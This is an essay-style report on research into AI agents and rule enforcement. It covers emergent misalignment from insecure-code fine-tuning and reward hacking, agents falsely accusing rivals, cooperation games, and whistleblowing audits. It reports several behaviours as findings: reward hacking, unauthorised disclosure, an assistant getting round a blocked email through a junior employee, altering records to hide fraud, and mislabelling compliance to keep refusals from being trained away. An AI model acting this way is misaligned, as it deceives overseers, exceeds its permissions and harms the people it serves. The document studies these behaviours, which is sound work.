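### Whether a small violation is a warning sign

A platform might want to remove an agent for a minor violation because the violation suggests that the agent will do something worse. Research on language models gives this idea some support. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code also behaved badly on unrelated tasks. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues then found that bad behavior also spread from reward hacking, in which a model cheats on its training tasks, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. This happened even though their training data contained no deliberately harmful examples.

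Ye and Steinhardt extended this finding to the abuse of an enforcement system. Agents fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code made false accusations against rivals. Agents fine-tuned on good advice made far fewer, so fine-tuning in itself was not the cause. A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave similar results. After 1,000 training examples, neither group filed any reports, and the first group's false reports increased between 10,000 and 20,000 examples.

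Betley and colleagues found no such spread when the person in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Miles Wang and colleagues largely undid it by fine-tuning the model on a few hundred good examples. MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced it by preventing the cheating, by using more varied safety training, or by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. A model told this still cheated, but the cheating no longer spread to other misconduct. Ordinary safety training based on conversations worked less well, because the model then behaved properly in conversation but not as an agent.

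This spread from narrow misconduct to worse resembles broken windows theory, but in Kelling and Wilson's account, disorder leads to crime through the reactions of other people, namely residents and robbers. Within a model, the spread needs no onlookers. Training on one kind of bad behaviour changes the model's general dispositions, so the same system that writes insecure code also lies about its rivals. Every copy of the model has the same dispositions, so one copy's misconduct reveals much more about the other copies than one man's drinking reveals about his neighbours.

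The remedy is also different, because the developer can change the training. This research provides no evidence that punishing a deployed agent for each breach would have the same effect. The result about permitted cheating is even a problem for the stricter view of minor rules, since the developer stopped the spread by allowing the small breach. This likely worked because the model no longer learned to associate cheating with being a system that deceives people. The closest equivalent on a street would be to legalise drinking on the steps so that drinkers stop thinking of themselves as outlaws, which no experiment on policing has tested.

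A single violation is also not a reliable warning, even when misbehavior spreads within a model. Suppose 5 percent of a platform's agents run on a dangerous, badly trained model, and 60 percent of these break an advertising rule in a given month. Suppose 20 percent of the other agents also break one, through carelessness or because the rule is ambiguous. Among 1,000 agents, 30 of the dangerous ones and 190 of the others would break a rule, so about six in seven violators would be no threat. Similarly, most people in North Carolina who broke probation rules but were spared prison were not arrested again.

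An operator has one advantage over a probation officer, which is that after a suspicious violation it can run many tests on the same model before deciding what to do, and the results will apply to every copy.

### Punishment in shared-resource games

Other experiments test whether language-model agents behave better when they can punish one another. Most use a public goods game. In a common version, four players each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot gives every player 0.4 tokens, so contributing one earns the group 1.6 but the contributor only 0.4. Human players typically start by contributing about half their tokens and give less over time. They contribute more if they can spend tokens to punish one another.

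Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran this game with Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes. Contributions stayed flat or rose over the ten rounds, and the option to punish lowered them slightly. The agents never began to cut their contributions the way people do, so punishment may have had little to correct. They also did not exploit the last round, even though a selfish player would have no later rounds to worry about.

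More capable models can be less cooperative. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents chose each round between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group whose members could not. An agent gave up a token each time it punished another, so each was better off if someone else did the enforcing. Models designed to reason at length before answering tended to free ride, contributing little or nothing while benefiting from the others' contributions.

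Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, compared a mild form of punishment with discussion. Twelve agents played in groups of four for twenty rounds. After each round they rated their partners. A bad rating reduced an agent's chance of joining good groups and could eventually exclude it, though this happened to fewer than 1 percent of agents. Agents that contributed less than their partners got worse ratings, as intended, but the ratings did little to make them contribute more in the next round. Discussion before each round produced a correction nearly six times as large.

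Even so, discussion did not raise average contributions overall. It mainly made the agents settle on a common level, and in one of the four models that level was lower. The only change that raised contributions in all four was asking each agent privately what it thought others usually gave and what they ought to give. This added 0.6 to 1.4 tokens, where the maximum contribution was 10. The result resembles the finding about Twitter users who had broken rules they did not know about, but it may be peculiar to language models, which respond strongly to whatever their instructions mention. All four models were small or old by the standards of late 2026.

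Agents may not need punishment to learn what the rules are. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), simulated agents learned rules by watching experienced agents and maintained them as the population changed. But these agents were disposed to follow any rule they inferred, so the experiment doesn't show how agents would behave if they knew a rule but preferred to break it.

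### Practising on trivial rules

The best evidence that enforcing a trivial rule can help comes from a simulation in which the agents had to learn everything by trial and error. *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2021) describes groups of eight agents collecting berries worth 4 points each in a small world. One kind of berry was poisonous. About 100 steps after an agent ate it, every later berry was worth only 1 point to that agent. The delay made it very hard for the agents to learn which berry had harmed them.

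In one version, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate one was marked with a colour that only the others could see. Any agent could fire a punishing beam that made its target lose 35 points. The shooter lost 20 points for firing at an unmarked agent and gained 15 for firing at a marked one. Each justified punishment therefore reduced the group's total by 20 points, but the agents still did better with the taboo than without it, because immediate punishment taught them to avoid the berry sooner.

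Köster and colleagues then added a second taboo, on a harmless berry. This "silly rule" protected nobody, and obeying it meant giving up good food. The agents nevertheless earned more in total, and learned both to enforce and to obey the rules faster. Violations of the silly rule gave them more practice at enforcement, because recognising a marked agent, reaching it and firing accurately takes the same skill whichever berry the agent ate. Once others enforced the taboos reliably, each agent could learn to respect the taboo that mattered. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2020), an earlier version of the study, found the benefit in the middle stages of learning.

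Policing harmless acts prevents harmful ones in this case because it trains the enforcers, so the benefit should shrink once they are competent. Police officers and language models start with much of that skill. A supporter of strict enforcement could cite this result, but the mechanism differs from broken windows, since eating the harmless berry does not lead anyone to eat the poisonous one.

The berry world also avoids the problem that ruined the simple reporting rule. The colour change identifies rule-breakers without error, and agents are heavily penalised for attacking an innocent one. In the advertising game, agents could accuse anyone without penalty, so practice in enforcement would have made them better at removing rivals.

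### Agents that report the people they work for

An agent may also find apparent wrongdoing by the person or company that uses it. In October 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a testing tool called Petri. In Petri, one AI system, the auditor, invents a situation and plays the people and software in it. The model under test responds, and a third model, the judge, scores the conversation. The first trial covered 14 models and 111 scenarios.

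In one set of tests, Anthropic made each model an agent inside an invented organisation and gave it a routine task, such as summarising documents for a meeting. Deep in the files was evidence of wrongdoing. Some models tried to report it without asking anyone. They did so more often when their instructions gave them wide freedom to act, when the organisation's leaders were involved in the wrongdoing, and when the wrongdoing was more serious.

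Some models also tried to report conduct that was explicitly harmless. In one scenario the company was dumping clean water into the ocean, and in another it was putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggested that the models might be following familiar story patterns more than trying to prevent harm. A secret memo about ocean dumping resembles the start of a well-known kind of story, even when the company is dumping only clean water.

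In a follow-up test of seven models, removing the encouragement to act independently from the instructions reduced reporting the most or nearly the most for every model. Removing the wrongdoing itself usually reduced it less. GPT-5 reported least, with an average score of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which fell below 0.05 without that encouragement. Operators can therefore prevent much of this behaviour by not telling agents to act boldly on their own judgement.

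These scores come from artificial situations. According to *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), the results of automated audits can depend on what the auditor model knows about its task, and models may act differently when they realise they are being tested. The harmless cases are still a serious warning, because most companies whose files an agent reads are not committing crimes. If an agent misreads even a small share of innocent files, most of its reports could be false, as with a platform's flags. A false report to the police or a journalist is also much harder to undo than a wrongly deleted comment.

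Later models rarely contacted outsiders on their own in a test of this kind. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models 20 times each through a scenario in which an AI company was about to publish a misleading safety result and its leaders had told the agent to drop the matter. One model made unauthorised disclosures in 3 of its runs, six did so once, and six never did, for a total of 9 runs out of 260. Twenty runs per model is too few to show that any model is safe, because a model with no disclosures in 20 runs could still disclose in as many as 16 percent of runs.

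The count also leaves out subtler behaviour. In one run Claude Opus 4.5, working as an office assistant, first raised its concern with the right people and accepted the leaders' decision. Then a key employee resigned and the evidence disappeared. The assistant tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. The assistant then turned to a frightened junior researcher, gave her the evidence, told her how outsiders were relying on the false result, and helped her word an innocent-looking question for a channel that other companies could read. It also told her repeatedly that she did not have to act. Lynch and colleagues had no reliable automatic way to count such cases, because each message looked reasonable on its own.

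The opposite failure was more common in another scenario, where the founder of a failing company had paid himself $35,000 and wanted to hide it from investors. GPT-5.5, working on his laptop, altered company records in 13 of 20 runs, and DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20. In one run, GPT-5.5 instead told a lawyer what it had found, then warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop. So an agent that never reports anyone can still do harm by helping with fraud.

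OpenAI's published rules for its models and Anthropic's for Claude both point to a middle course, in which the agent objects and refuses to continue. OpenAI's rules forbid a model from acting as "an enforcer of laws or morality". Refusal resembles an officer's warning, since it leaves the decision to people who may know more and does little damage if the agent has misunderstood. However, a determined fraudster can carry on without the agent. *AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that developers could probably train AI systems to report misconduct well, because the systems can see evidence that people miss and nobody has yet tried to match their reports to the strength of that evidence. The harmless cases from 2025, such as a company putting sugar in candy, would be a reasonable first test of this training, because a system that reports them is not ready to make real reports.

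The checker of such reports may also be an AI system, as in the advertising game, and the penalty can affect its verdict. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label whether another AI system had followed its operator's instructions, using transcripts in which it had refused for ethical reasons. The correct label was always "non-compliant". When the instructions added that developers would use this label to train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86 percent of the time. When the stated consequence was reversed, the figure was 17 percent.

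Models from other companies were affected much less, but the transcripts concerned causes that Claude models are especially likely to defend. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 7 percent, mostly because the model then declined to answer. An operator who wants accurate labels could therefore keep the penalty out of the checker's instructions, define each violation narrowly, and let the checker refer doubtful cases to a person.
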